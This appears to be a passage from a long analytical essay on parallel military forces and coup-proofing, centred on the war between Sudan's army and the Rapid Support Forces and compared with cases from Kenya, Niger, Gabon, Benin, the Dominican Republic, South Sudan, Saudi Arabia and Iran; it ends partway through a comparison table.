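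The pay attracted recruits from all over Sudan and from Chad. By early 2023, outside estimates of the RSF's strength started at about 70,000, which Craze and Makawi consider too low. The RSF claimed 300,000. But the force still depended on the state. The government had paid the RSF's wages and supplied instructors, and about 500 army officers were serving in its command structure when the war began. In March 2023, a month before the fighting started, the central bank transferred $50 million to a bank that financed the RSF.

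### Protection from coups or cheap counterinsurgency

According to Craze and Makawi, Bashir formed the RSF as a single force outside the army's command because the Darfur militias had begun to fight one another and the government, and because he feared a coup by his own generals.

In *How the Rise of the Rapid Support Forces Sparked Sudan’s Meteoric Descent*, D'Agoôt, a former deputy chief of Sudanese intelligence, emphasizes counterinsurgency, describing a force that the government created to fight rebels cheaply and that outgrew this role. The army also benefited at first. In *Surviving revolution and democratisation*, a study based on interviews with officers over more than a decade, Verhoeven points out that the RSF and older militias did the ugliest fighting and bore the legal risks, so the army could keep presenting itself as the builder of the nation.

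Protection from coups became more important later. Verhoeven writes that Bashir encouraged the RSF's growth to balance both the army and the intelligence service. Army commanders warned him about a "state within the state", but he was not interested. By 2017 the RSF answered directly to him and had become his praetorian guard, so it was clearly a counterweight.

The RSF's earlier purpose still shaped it. The Arab rulers Quinlivan studied staffed their guards through family, tribe or sect, but Bashir's counterweight to the army belonged to another man's family, and its commander had risen by recruiting fighters and finding ways to pay them. Bolte argues that weak governments facing strong rebels cannot risk restraining their militias, and that militia leaders use this time to gather the resources they will need when the government no longer wants them. The RSF gathered resources for about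 a decade, and Bashir's fear of the army gave him a further reason not to stop it.

### April 2019: the guard joins the army

Mass protests against Bashir began in December 2018, after years of economic decline. The rivalry between his services seems to have sped up his fall, although it should have made it difficult for them to move against him together.

In Verhoeven's account, Salah Gosh, who headed the intelligence service, and Hemedti both concluded that the government had become too unpopular to save, and each began to use the protests to improve his own position after Bashir. Meanwhile, junior army officers were disobeying orders and protecting demonstrators from riot police, so the generals had reason to fear that the army would split. The generals would also lose standing among the security services if Gosh and Hemedti removed Bashir without them, so they decided to join in. When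 Bashir ordered an Islamist militia stationed south of Khartoum to clear the protesters from outside army headquarters, senior commanders physically stopped it from deploying.

Each service therefore feared being the last to abandon the president. Counterbalancing hinders a coup when each force expects the others to resist it, but once they expect one another to desert, their rivalry gives every commander a reason to abandon the president early.

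Hemedti could also expect to do well without Bashir. He had his own money, a large force and patrons in the Gulf. Craze and Makawi write that Hemedti and Burhan each presented himself to the Emiratis as a future non-Islamist ruler of Sudan while their troops were in Yemen. In Paine's model, a force with such prospects has little reason to fight for the ruler.

### The partnership behind the October 2021 coup

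After Bashir fell, Hemedti helped keep Gosh from taking over the military council that now ruled the country. In August 2019 the council agreed to share power with the Forces of Freedom and Change (FFC), a coalition of parties and civil groups from the uprising. Burhan became chairman of the new Sovereign Council and made Hemedti his deputy. The generals had also formally removed the RSF from the army's command, so it answered only to the presidency, which was vacant.

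A massacre had meanwhile made Hemedti dependent on the army. On 3 June 2019 security forces, mostly from the RSF, attacked the protest camp outside army headquarters and killed many unarmed civilians. Burhan's council had approved the operation. Verhoeven reports evidence that army leaders may have set a trap for the RSF by urging it on and promising help that they did not fully provide. This evidence comes partly from interviews, and members of each force had good reason to blame the other. Whatever the army leaders intended, the massacre made Hemedti an outcast to Western diplomats and exposed him to possible prosecution under a civilian government, so he needed Burhan's protection.

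The army used its advantage to reduce the intelligence service and strip it of its troops. It also supported the withdrawal from Yemen and new rules for the gold trade, both of which threatened the RSF's income. The RSF and the army spied on each other and competed for posts and business.

Civilian politicians then gave the two forces a reason to cooperate. A committee with wide powers was seizing assets from people linked to the old regime, and reformers wanted the army to give up its companies. Burhan became convinced that the army was the real target. On 25 October 2021 the army, the RSF and what remained of the intelligence service occupied positions around Khartoum and arrested the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok. Verhoeven thinks the army was willing to act with the RSF because the RSF had accepted the army's seniority. Craze and Makawi think Hemedti joined Burhan because it was the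 easiest course left after he had failed to find allies among protesters, traditional leaders and Darfur's former rebels.

The partnership lasted only as long as both forces needed protection from civilians. After the 2021 coup, Bashir's supporters began to return to official posts, and many had never forgiven Hemedti for turning on Bashir in 2019. Hemedti soon called the coup a mistake.

### The dispute over absorption

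In December 2022 Burhan, Hemedti and civilian leaders signed the Framework Agreement, which was meant to restore civilian government and also raised the question of merging the RSF into the army. *How Sudan's military factions set path to war as mediation stalled* (2023), a Reuters reconstruction published in The EastAfrican, draws on interviews with nearly a dozen people on and around both sides. It reports that Hemedti wanted the merger to take ten years. The army wanted it done faster, and Burhan's hard-line deputy, Shams al-Din Kabbashi, was pressing for two years.

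Transferring a force of 100,000 men over ten years would mean moving about 10,000 a year, while doing it in two years would mean moving 50,000 a year. The slower plan would leave Hemedti able to resist for longer if the army broke its promises. But it would also leave the army with a rival in the capital for another decade, and that rival had grown more than tenfold in the previous ten years.

They also disagreed about command. Burhan insisted that Hemedti report to him, while Hemedti said that only an elected parliament could settle the chain of command. This was probably harder to resolve than the timetable, because once Hemedti took Burhan's orders, the army could begin to control appointments and deployments throughout the RSF, whatever the schedule. Hemedti faced the commitment problem that makes it attractive to fight before being absorbed, and Craze and Makawi write that he knew quick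 absorption would mean the end of the RSF. A senior diplomat involved in the talks nevertheless thought that agreement was possible, and that neither man wanted to give way first.

Both sides had been preparing to fight since late 2022. They recruited heavily in Darfur, where the RSF did better by offering local leaders cars, money and military ranks. Some of those leaders sent men to its training camps around Khartoum. According to officials quoted in Middle East Eye's *Sudan*, Hemedti spent months trying to place troops near the country's five main military airports, and put anti-aircraft guns in the capital. A force that had no aircraft and feared an air attack would be likely to take these steps, but they would also help it seize power. The army's air force spent more than a week studying the positions of RSF camps, and a small committee of generals planned for war.

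Burhan and Hemedti met for the last time on 8 April at a farm outside Khartoum. Burhan asked Hemedti to withdraw the RSF from El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, and to stop bringing troops into Khartoum. Hemedti wanted Egypt, an ally of Burhan, to remove its forces from an air base at Merowe, north of the capital. Two mediators told Reuters that the men seemed to agree to reduce tensions, but Sudanese officials told Middle East Eye that neither would give way. Mediators arranged another meeting for 10 a.m. on 15 April, but by then the war had begun.

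### Who fired first

Each side says the other attacked. Moussa Khadam Mohamed, an adviser to Hemedti, told Reuters that gunfire woke RSF troops at the Soba camp in southern Khartoum, and that they looked over the walls and saw army cannon. Sources close to the army told Middle East Eye that some 2,000 RSF fighters attacked Burhan's residence, inside army headquarters, from three directions. They said that the attackers killed 35 members of his guard and that he only just escaped. REDRESS's *Sudan News Update April 16 Special Edition* (2023) collected eyewitness reports from the same morning. Together these sources give the following sequence:

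| Time on 15 April | Reported event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 8:30 a.m. | Shooting starts at Soba | Three eyewitnesses and an RSF adviser, in The EastAfrican |
| 8:50 a.m. | RSF fighters approach army headquarters | Sources close to the army, in Middle East Eye |
| 9 to 10 a.m. | The RSF's Soba camp appears to be under attack, and armed men in RSF uniforms enter the airport | REDRESS |
| 9:20 a.m. | Army vehicles manoeuvre at Soba | Video seen by Middle East Eye |
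| By evening | The RSF says it holds the presidential palace, state television, Burhan's residence and the airport | NPR |

The reported times support the RSF's claim that the fighting started at Soba. Even the army's sources put the assault on Burhan's residence twenty minutes after the first reported shots there, although they insist that the fighting began at the airport. Sudan Tribune's *Fighting broke out in Sudan between national army and RSF militiamen* (2023) also places the start in Soba. But the location doesn't establish who started the fighting. RSF soldiers who saw army guns outside their camp could have fired first, and the video shows army vehicles there only fifty minutes later.

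The evidence on what the RSF intended favours the army's account. An attack by 2,000 men from three directions would be hard to organise in twenty minutes, even with fighters already living in the district. According to Craze and Makawi, another of Hemedti's advisers, Youssef Izzat, was in a television studio on 16 April, ready to announce a temporary military council and future elections. So the RSF had a plan for taking power. It may have meant to strike first, or may have kept the plan ready in case the army struck first.

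Another theory is that Bashir's Islamist supporters inside and outside the army, who wanted to wreck the Framework Agreement, were to blame for the war. Hemedti's adviser and leading members of the FFC both make this accusation, but they had a common interest in doing so, because parts of the FFC had allied with Hemedti. Days before the war, Bashir's last prime minister told supporters that they were readier than before to take up arms, but Reuters could not establish whether he or Bashir had any part in the outbreak.

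Bolte wrote within days that the RSF had launched the assault, but Reuters and Middle East Eye could not determine who fired first, and Craze and Makawi still called the question contested in 2025. If the RSF attacked Burhan to replace him, this was a coup attempt that escalated into civil war, but if the army attacked the camps first, it was an attempt to disarm a parallel force.

### Why neither side could win quickly

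The army had aircraft, tanks and artillery but was short of infantry. The RSF had supplied much of the army's infantry before the war, according to ACLED, an organisation that collects data on armed conflict. Bashir had divided military roles between the two forces, so each had what the other lacked. The RSF surrounded most of the army's bases in Khartoum on the first day, and its siege of army headquarters lasted 21 months. It could not capture all the bases, and the army could not get its soldiers out of them. The army relied on bombing to try to spare its soldiers, while the RSF lost many of its own in massed frontal assaults.

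The army's control of the air became less useful as the RSF obtained better weapons. The UN Panel reports that the RSF deployed armed drones, howitzers, rocket launchers and anti-aircraft missiles from July 2023. Small Arms Survey's *New HSBA Briefing Paper on MANPADS and the RSF in Sudan* counts at least eight models of portable anti-aircraft missile among the RSF's weapons.

Neither side could cut off the other's money. The army owned companies in livestock, banking, land and manufacturing, and Hemedti's family had businesses abroad. The RSF also looted Khartoum's banks and then let many of its newer recruits live by looting. The looting kept men in the field but slowed the force, because fighters stopped to strip the towns they took and many left the front to carry the goods home or to market.

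Foreign governments made up for many of the losses. UN experts and others say the UAE supports the RSF, which the UAE denies. More than 120 flights landed near an Emirati field hospital in eastern Chad in the second half of 2023, allegedly carrying military equipment. The RSF also got fuel from Libya through the networks of Khalifa Haftar, who controls the country's east, and some weapons from Wagner early in the war. Egypt and Saudi Arabia back the army. An Egyptian military source told Middle East Eye that Egyptian pilots were flying Sudanese warplanes, but an official close to the army denied it.

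### The course of the war

During the first months, the RSF tried to drive the army out of Khartoum, and its Arab allies attacked non-Arab civilians in Darfur. The worst killings were in El Geneina, the capital of West Darfur, where the UN Panel estimates that 10,000 to 15,000 people died. Many of the victims were Masalit. Craze and Makawi argue that local militias had their own goals in the city and that the killings damaged the RSF politically. But they reject the RSF's claim that it had no part in the killings, because its senior commanders took part in the decisions and supplied the attackers.

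Between 26 October and 22 November 2023, the RSF captured the army's headquarters in four of Darfur's five states. In December it took Wad Madani, a city south-east of Khartoum, after the army withdrew without explanation. More than 500,000 people fled, and the army seemed to be losing the war.

The army recovered by raising other parallel forces. Several former rebel groups from Darfur joined it in November 2023. It also revived militias from Bashir's time, including the Islamist al-Baraa Ibn Malik Brigade, which has recruited about 20,000 men, according to ACLED. The most important addition was the Sudan Shield Forces. Military intelligence had created this militia in 2022 as a check on the former rebels, but it fought for the RSF from August 2023. In October 2024 its commander, Abu Aqla Kaikal, defected to the army, which opened the way to Khartoum. The army recaptured the presidential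 palace on 21 March 2025 and announced five days later that it controlled the capital, though the RSF held parts of Omdurman, across the Nile, until May.

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2025) describes how the RSF kept most of Darfur through 2024, partly by setting communities against each other over disputed land. El Fasher was the army's last stronghold in the region. In April 2023 local leaders had divided the city between the army and the RSF, with former rebels in a buffer zone between them. The truce held for most of a year but broke down after two of the main rebel movements sided with the army. Full-scale fighting started in April 2024, and the RSF besieged the city until it captured the army's base there on 26 October 2025. The siege had tied down thousands of RSF fighters while the army was retaking central Sudan.

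In late 2026 the army has a slight advantage. Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026) reports that the army is advancing slowly towards Darfur while the RSF makes small gains in the south-east, near Ethiopia. Senior RSF officers are changing sides almost every week, according to ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan’s war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026). The RSF's director of counterintelligence, who comes from Hemedti's tribe, left in November. Another commander, who left in October, accused Hemedti of concentrating power in the hands of his relatives. Almost two dozen countries met in Geneva that month to discuss how to reach a ceasefire, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Conflict* (2026).

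The defectors are letting the army absorb their forces, which Hemedti refused to do. Burhan offered amnesty and places in the army within days of the war's outbreak, and repeated the offer in 2026. A commander who brings over a few hundred men gives up much less than Hemedti would have, and can bargain while the army still needs help. Many Sudanese fear that these officers will escape punishment for atrocities. The army is also taking in many men who changed sides for money or safety, and some could do so again.

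The war has displaced some 13 million people and brought famine to parts of the country. ABC News puts the number of deaths at nearly 60,000, but it is probably much higher. The RSF put its own dead at 20,000 by about the end of 2024. Adding the UN Panel's estimate for El Geneina gives 30,000 to 35,000 deaths among one side's soldiers and in one city, before the fall of El Fasher.

### Rival explanations

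Bashir's counterbalancing explains why Sudan had two armies in one capital, under commanders who did not answer to each other. Craze and Makawi think it was perhaps inevitable that his security services would turn on one another once he was gone. Without the RSF, a quarrel among generals in April 2023 would more likely have led to an ordinary coup. But counterbalancing does not explain why the two forces went to war when they did. The RSF had operated in Khartoum since 2013 and had twice joined the army in seizing power. Nor does counterbalancing explain why the RSF became so strong. Bashir could have kept a small guard of relatives near the palace, as other rulers did, but he chose a force that could also fight rebels and earn money abroad.

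The failed transition better explains the timing of the fighting. While Bashir ruled, he could settle disputes between his services and had no need to merge them. After 2019 nobody stood above Burhan and Hemedti, and the civilians who wanted a single army had no troops to enforce an agreement. Ehud Yaari, an adviser to the Israeli government on Sudan, told Middle East Eye that mediators made "a massive blunder" by proposing to integrate the RSF, and that this set off the fighting. This is partly fair, since the Framework Agreement turned the dispute into a crisis. But leaving the RSF alone would not have been safe either, because it was still recruiting and the army would not have tolerated it indefinitely.

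Neither account explains why so many men were willing to fight for Hemedti, or why the war in Darfur became a campaign against particular peoples. Explaining these requires looking at how a small elite from central Sudan has ruled the rest of the country. Its governments neglected Darfur, armed one part of the population against another and recruited soldiers there without promoting many of them to high command. Rift Valley Institute (2023) lists this concentration of power among the roots of the war, together with Bashir's militias and the derailed transition. The elite's dominance also helps explain why a compromise was difficult, since many officers and politicians in Khartoum regarded Hemedti as an uneducated outsider. But the RSF had spent years killing people in Darfur for the government, so its war with the army was not a revolt of the neglected regions against the centre. The elite's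 dominance is also much older than this war, so it cannot by itself explain why the war began when it did.

Foreign support best explains how long the war has lasted. When the Sudanese state stopped paying the RSF, Hemedti could turn to the UAE, and new supply routes through Chad, Libya and South Sudan helped him conquer most of Darfur. Most of these routes opened after April 2023, so they cannot have caused the war, although money from Yemen had already helped make the RSF strong enough to fight. Cameron Hudson, a former American official, says in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News that money helps the RSF recruit and keep fighters. The defections of 2026 support his view that money cannot fix the RSF's basic weakness, which is that it is largely an alliance of tribes held together by pay.

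## Other parallel forces that protected, overthrew or fought

Wagner and the Rapid Support Forces became famous because they turned on the states that had armed them. A palace guard that protects its ruler for thirty years gets little attention abroad. The Russian and Sudanese cases therefore show how a parallel force can become a danger, but they are not evidence of how often this happens.

### What famous failures cannot show

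Choosing cases by their outcome is a form of selection bias that can hide what caused the outcome. Suppose there are 200 parallel forces, of which 20 have their own income and 180 do not, and four in each group rebel. A researcher who studies only the eight rebellions will find that half of the rebels had their own income, and may conclude that income makes no difference. In fact, 20 percent of the forces with their own income rebelled, compared with about 2 percent of the others, but the researcher cannot calculate these rates without also counting the forces that stayed loyal.

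Counterbalancing also looks more dangerous when one starts from civil wars than when one starts from coup attempts. In a 2016 project description, *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, De Bruin writes that about a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup, but her book finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war. Both can be true. For example, if 15 of 400 coup attempts escalated to civil war and there were 60 civil wars in total, 25 percent of the wars would have begun that way, but fewer than 4 percent of the coup attempts would have escalated.

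Studies of rulers who counterbalanced and survived have the opposite fault, since they leave out those who were overthrown. De Bruin tried to avoid this by examining both successful and failed coups.

### De Bruin's sixteen coup attempts

Four of the sixteen coup attempts in De Bruin's case studies succeeded, compared with nearly half of coup attempts in general. But sixteen cases are too few to measure a success rate, and De Bruin used them to find out how counterweights work.

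De Bruin's two explanations predict different events. If counterweights mainly create a coordination problem, plotters should avoid approaching them, get caught when they do, or strike without knowing who will join. If counterweights mainly resist, their soldiers should fight, or the plotters should use men and time to keep them out of the way. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found much more evidence of resistance.

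Case studies of coup attempts may understate the coordination problem. Plotters who cannot find partners may give up before they act publicly, so their plans never appear in a list of attempts. De Bruin's statistics show no fewer attempts in countries with counterweights, which suggests that very many plots are not abandoned this way. But those countries may also have had more officers who wanted a coup.

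Her book describes in detail how counterbalancing affected coup attempts in Kenya under Daniel arap Moi, Morocco under King Hassan II, and Panama under Manuel Noriega.

### Kenya, August 1982

Kenya's General Service Unit (GSU) is a paramilitary police force. According to a 1975 American intelligence briefing reproduced in Africommons' *History–Kenyatta, the Kenyan military and GSU* (2011), the country's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, kept the army small because it was the only important institution that his ethnic group, the Kikuyu, did not control. He kept the GSU heavily armed, mobile and mainly Kikuyu, "apparently as a counterweight to the army". Kenyatta's successor, Moi, who was not a Kikuyu, inherited this force when Kenyatta died in 1978.

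At about 2 a.m. on 1 August 1982, junior members of the air force rebelled. They took three air bases, Nairobi's international airport, the post office and the state radio station. Most of the army was on exercises in the north. In an account for Kenya's Standard newspaper, the historian Charles Hornsby writes that the rebels expected support from the army and the GSU, but neither joined them. The rebels did not take army headquarters or capture any of the politicians on their list, and many of them got drunk and went looting. Moi was at his farm in the Rift Valley, where his escort hid him in a maize field.

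The rebels also planned to bomb the headquarters of the army and the GSU with two fighter jets. Hornsby reports that the men who loaded the bombs sabotaged them and that the pilots dropped them over forest. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Kenya clears up after failed coup by Air Force*, written that week, says planes hit the GSU's headquarters and killed people there. Hornsby is probably right, because a retired army pilot quoted in The Citizen's *Secrets of 1982 coup that shook Kenya* also recalls that the jets dropped their bombs in the forest, although he names different targets.

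The army's deputy commander, Mahmoud Mohammed, led the counterattack. His troops recaptured the radio station at about 9.30 or 10 a.m. and broadcast that the rebels had lost, which discouraged anyone still deciding whether to join. Army helicopters then fired rockets at Eastleigh air base, the centre of the revolt. The rebel leader, a senior private named Hezekiah Ochuka, fled to Tanzania in a transport plane. Tanzania later returned him to Kenya, where he was hanged.

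The GSU did fight that day, but at least once it fought loyal soldiers. About 20 loyal army men had persuaded nearly 200 air force personnel at the Embakasi garrison to give up their weapons. GSU officers from a nearby base then attacked the garrison. The army men drove them off with helicopter gunships and flew to another barracks for help, because they expected the GSU to return with reinforcements. The Citizen does not explain the attack, but the GSU most likely thought the rebels still held the garrison. The two forces had separate commands, and the garrison's telephone lines were down.

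The GSU probably doesn't deserve most of the credit for saving Moi. According to a CIA document written after the revolt, the army, until then apolitical, put it down. The GSU helped mainly by refusing to join, and such a disorganised coup might have failed anyway. One of the army pilots blames the failure on Ochuka, who involved few officers and could not control his men. The rivalry between the army and the air force was probably at least as important. At Embakasi their officers had stopped eating together, and airmen refused to salute army superiors. This rivalry divided the regular forces much as a counterweight is supposed to.

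The government counted 159 dead, while unofficial estimates ranged from 600 to 1,800. The government arrested more than 3,000 people, including the entire air force, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *Kenya*. Declassified UK reports that Moi also changed the composition of the GSU.

### Rescuers who became plotters

In July 1971 about a thousand army cadets attacked King Hassan's birthday party at his seaside palace at Skhirat and killed many of the guests. General Mohamed Medbouh, who ran the king's military household, was one of the leaders. General Mohamed Oufkir, the interior minister, put down the revolt and became defence minister. In August 1972 air force jets tried to shoot down the king's airliner, and the government named Oufkir as the organiser.

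Similarly, in Panama, Major Moisés Giroldi helped Noriega defeat a coup attempt in March 1988, according to UCDP's *Panama*, then led one himself in October 1989. His company was lightly armed, and the Los Angeles Times' *Insurrection in Panama* reports that he seems to have chosen a time when Battalion 2000, the main combat unit, was away on exercises. The coup failed because Battalion 2000 returned from 25 miles east of Panama City and another unit arrived from Rio Hato, 55 miles to the west.

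Giroldi's timing supports De Bruin's emphasis on resistance, because Giroldi was evidently more worried about who would fight him than about finding partners. But Battalion 2000 and Giroldi's own company both belonged to the Panama Defense Forces, so Panama is better evidence for keeping several strong units apart than for creating a force outside the army's command.

Medbouh, Oufkir and Giroldi were all close enough to their rulers to protect them, and the same access helped them attack. These cases do not show that most trusted officers eventually rebel, because nobody has counted those who put down a coup and later retired without rebelling.

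### Presidential guards in Niger, Gabon and Benin

General Abdourahamane Tchiani took command of Niger's presidential guard in 2011. In March 2021 his men stopped an attempt to seize the palace two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration as president. On 26 July 2023 the same guard locked Bazoum in his residence. Bazoum had reportedly been about to dismiss Tchiani.

The guard was much smaller than the army, and at first the president's office announced that the army was ready to attack it. The next day the army's chief of staff accepted the takeover, saying he wanted to avoid bloodshed between the forces and protect the president and his family. This may have been partly an excuse, since many army officers had their own complaints about Bazoum. But the army did have good reason to hold back, because Tchiani already had Bazoum and a rescue attempt might have got him killed. An ordinary coup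 plotter has to fight through the guard to reach the president.

In the earlier example from Paine's model, the army had an even chance of winning and would fight only if the ruler's survival was worth at least 0.6 to it. If taking the president hostage cuts the chance of a successful rescue to one in five, the threshold rises to 0.4 × (0.5/0.2 + 0.5) = 1.2. An army that valued the ruler's survival at 0.8 would fight for him in an ordinary coup but not in this one.

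In Gabon the head of the Republican Guard, General Brice Oligui Nguema, took power on 30 August 2023, minutes after officials declared that President Ali Bongo had won another term. Bongo's family had ruled since 1967, and few people believed the result. Crowds celebrated in the capital, Libreville. The officers who announced the coup came from the army and the gendarmerie as well as the guard, so the other forces shared power from the first day. Oligui won a presidential election in April 2025.

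The armies of Niger and Gabon therefore accepted the guards' coups for different reasons. In Niger, the guard held a hostage, and resisting it risked fighting in the capital. In Gabon, the guard offered the other forces places in a government that looked more popular than the old one.

In neighbouring Benin, by contrast, the Republican Guard fought for President Patrice Talon when soldiers attacked his residence in Cotonou on 7 December 2025. Benin Web TV summarised the account that the guard's commander, Colonel Dieudonné Tévoédjrè, gave to the French broadcaster RFI. At 2.10 a.m. two senior officers reported that masked men were attacking their homes. Tévoédjrè says he realised at once that the attacks were connected and put his unit on its highest alert. The mutineers reached the residence at about 5 a.m., so if his times are right, the guard had almost three hours to prepare. He had an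 interest in presenting his unit well.

*2025 Beninese coup attempt*, an online encyclopedia entry, reports that more than 100 guards took part in the battle. The entry also says the mutineers exploited confusion between units. The commander of the National Guard, a separate force, asked its quick reaction troops to rescue one of the officers whose homes were under attack. Those troops were part of the plot and abducted the officer instead. The plotters also took the commander hostage.

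The Republican Guard had help in defeating the coup. International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) credits the defeat to loyal forces, supported by Nigerian air power and French help with intelligence. AFP's *Benin president says bulk of military not behind failed coup* (2025) reports Talon's later statement that no significant part of the army had joined and that the leaders had recruited young trainees. Talon had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but the coup did collapse within hours. The guard contributed by keeping the mutineers from capturing Talon until help came.

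According to DW, the alleged leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, had once served in Talon's protection detail. He was no longer in it by December 2025, so unlike Tchiani he had to attack the residence from outside.

### Two coups in the Dominican Republic

The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and one that became a civil war in 1965. De Bruin compares them to show how a counterweight can make a coup escalate. The same parallel force was central to both coups.

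Rafael Trujillo, the Dominican dictator killed by gunmen in 1961, had set up the Armed Forces Training Center (CEFA, its Spanish initials) to watch over the other services. The American military historian Lawrence Yates, in *Power Pack* (1988), describes CEFA as an elite force, despite its name, with nearly 2,000 infantry, tanks and artillery, independent of the other services. It shared the San Isidro base, less than ten miles from the capital, with much of the air force. The base held 4,000 armed men, all the country's tanks and most of its air power. The army had more soldiers, but they were scattered and mostly badly trained.

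In September 1963 CEFA's commander, Elías Wessin y Wessin, led the overthrow of Juan Bosch, the elected president. No other strong force opposed Wessin, and a civilian junta took office. By 1965 Donald Reid Cabral headed the junta and depended on Wessin for protection. But army officers resented CEFA's privileges, and to placate them Reid let it be known that his alliance with Wessin was temporary.

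On 22 April 1965 Reid dismissed seven officers for plotting to bring Bosch back. Two days later he sent the army's chief of staff to dismiss four more, and the plotters arrested the chief of staff. By that afternoon between 1,000 and 1,500 soldiers had joined them. They entered the capital during the night and gave weapons to civilians.

Reid turned to Wessin and made him secretary for the armed forces, but Wessin stayed at San Isidro. Yates explains that Wessin did not know how strong the rebels were, would lose his power if he lost his tanks, and suspected that the air force might turn against him while his men were in the city. Reid's earlier slight probably also made him less willing to help. On Sunday morning the rebels arrested Reid, and the force that was supposed to protect his government did not intervene.

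Wessin began to fight only when it became clear who would replace Reid. The rebels swore in one of Bosch's allies as provisional president and prepared to bring Bosch home. Wessin had personally overthrown Bosch and thought him a communist. That afternoon, aircraft from San Isidro attacked the palace and the rebel camps with the reluctant support of the American embassy. More civilians joined the rebels. The United States began landing troops on 28 April and eventually sent about 20,000, according to the Library of Congress' *Civil War and United States Intervention, 1965*.

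CEFA had the same base and commander in both years and was far better armed than its rivals in both, so these features cannot explain why only the later coup escalated. The counterweight itself made the 1963 coup, which nobody resisted, while the 1965 coup came from the army and threatened the counterweight if it succeeded. Wessin's conduct closely fits De Bruin's commitment problem, except that he fought to keep a particular enemy from taking power rather than to save the ruler, whom he had already abandoned.

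The coups also differed in other ways. Bosch had many supporters in the capital, and the rebels armed them. Without those civilians, CEFA's tanks might have ended the revolt in a day.

### South Sudan, December 2013

South Sudan's civil war began inside the presidential guard. President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, had dismissed his vice-president, Riek Machar, a Nuer, in July 2013. On the night of 15 December, Dinka and Nuer members of the guard began shooting at each other in their barracks in Juba, the capital. Kiir accused Machar of attempting a coup, but an African Union commission later concluded that the evidence did not point to one.

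Two earlier decisions had made the forces easy to split. From 2006 the army only nominally absorbed tens of thousands of men, many of them Nuer, from militias that had fought against it, and often left them under their old commanders. Kiir meanwhile arranged for thousands of young Dinka from his home region to be recruited outside the army's normal system, reportedly over the objections of its chief of staff. Some of them trained at his farm near Juba.

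After the fighting at the barracks, soldiers and these recruits killed Nuer civilians across the city. Within about a week, the commanders of army divisions at Bor and Bentiu had defected to Machar. Uganda sent troops to help Kiir. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that the war had caused nearly 400,000 deaths by April 2018.

Kiir's irregular recruits probably made the war worse, but they were not its only cause. The army contained men who trusted their old commanders more than their new ones, and it might have broken up even if there had been no parallel force. South Sudan shows the danger of absorbing armed groups hastily as much as the danger of counterbalancing. Less than ten years later, Sudan's generals were arguing over how fast to absorb the Rapid Support Forces. Neither a merger that leaves units intact nor one that threatens to dissolve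 them is obviously safe.

### Saudi Arabia's National Guard since 2000

Saudi Arabia's National Guard has never attacked the king or fought the army, though it is about as large as the army and has had American trainers since the 1970s. It also had its own commander, Prince Abdullah, who took charge in the early 1960s and kept control after he became king in 2005. His son Mutaib succeeded him as commander in 2010.

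Other princes controlled the army and the interior ministry's troops, so the forces balanced branches of the royal family as well as one another. King Salman, who came to the throne in 2015, ended this balance. He gave the defence ministry to his son Mohammed, and in June 2017 he removed the interior minister, Mohammed bin Nayef. On 4 November 2017 he dismissed Mutaib, and the authorities detained him in a Riyadh hotel with dozens of other princes, officials and businessmen. The Guard did not intervene, and the authorities released Mutaib a few weeks later, reportedly after he paid more than $1 billion.

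Like Prigozhin and Hemedti, Mutaib was about to lose a large force that he regarded as his, but he learned of it too late to act. The Guard's men also had little reason to risk their lives for a prince's job, because the king was not abolishing the Guard and they kept their units and state salaries. The Guard and the army still have separate commands, but both now depend on the crown prince's goodwill, so they no longer check him as they once checked rival princes.

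### Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards

Iran's clerics created the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in 1979 because they distrusted the army they had inherited from the shah. In July 1980 the new government uncovered a coup plot among air force and army officers and arrested hundreds of them. The Guards later acquired their own navy and air force, a volunteer militia called the Basij, and a large construction business. By common estimates, the Guards had about 190,000 men before the recent wars, while the army's ground forces had about 350,000.

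The two forces competed for money and weapons for more than four decades without going to war with each other. Both answered to the supreme leader, who appointed their commanders and replaced them from time to time. The Guards had their own income, like the Rapid Support Forces, but no commander owned the Guards or could leave them to his relatives.

The wars of 2025 and 2026 have tested this arrangement. Senior commanders died in the fighting with the United States and Israel, and the leadership had to replace the heads of the general staff, the Guards and the Basij, according to the Turkish site Haksöz Haber. Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father as supreme leader, made the top appointments in early August 2026. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman 2026), written for the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, says the appointments empowered a new group of hardliners.

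Several observers think that the Guards now dominate the state. *Die Islamischen Revolutionsgarden*, published by the German reservists' association (Reservistenverband), calls them the new centre of power. The Italian newspaper Il Post had already concluded in April that the military was in command. Al Nuaimi (2026) argues in an opinion article for an Abu Dhabi newspaper that the Guards are deciding who still belongs to the regime's inner circle, and that the regime's next opponents will come from the people they exclude. None of these writers is close to the decisions in Tehran, and Gulf governments have their own quarrel with the Guards, but all three sources agree that power has shifted towards the military.

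Iranian state media describe a more harmonious system. Press TV's *Iran’s new military command and strategic shift toward offensive deterrence* (2026) presents the August appointments as a step towards unified command. In September the chiefs of the army and the Guards promised "unbreakable unity", according to Press TV's *Iran’s Army, IRGC chiefs vow to maintain unbreakable unity* (2026). State media would print such a promise even if the two forces were at odds. Still, they have not fought each other openly, even after commanders died and a new leader took over.

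If the outside observers are right, Iran's parallel force has gained much of what a coup would have given it without carrying one out. A list of coups would count this as a success for counterbalancing. The war may also be holding the two forces together, as an outside threat keeps the general loyal in McMahon and Slantchev's model, so peace could weaken that restraint.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists these forces alongside Wagner and the Rapid Support Forces. It leaves out Morocco and Panama, where no single parallel force clearly decided the outcome.

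| Force | Strength against the army | Own income | Foreign backer | Near the capital | Personal commander | Absorption dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, GSU, 1982 | Weaker | No | No | Yes | No | No | Stayed loyal; coup failed |
| Benin, Republican Guard, 2025 | Weaker | No | Nigeria and France helped the government | Yes | No sign of one | No | Defended the president; coup failed |
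| Niger, presidential guard, 2023 | Weaker | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, but commander reportedly faced dismissal | Took power |
| Gabon, Republican Guard, 2023 | Strong in the capital | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Took power |
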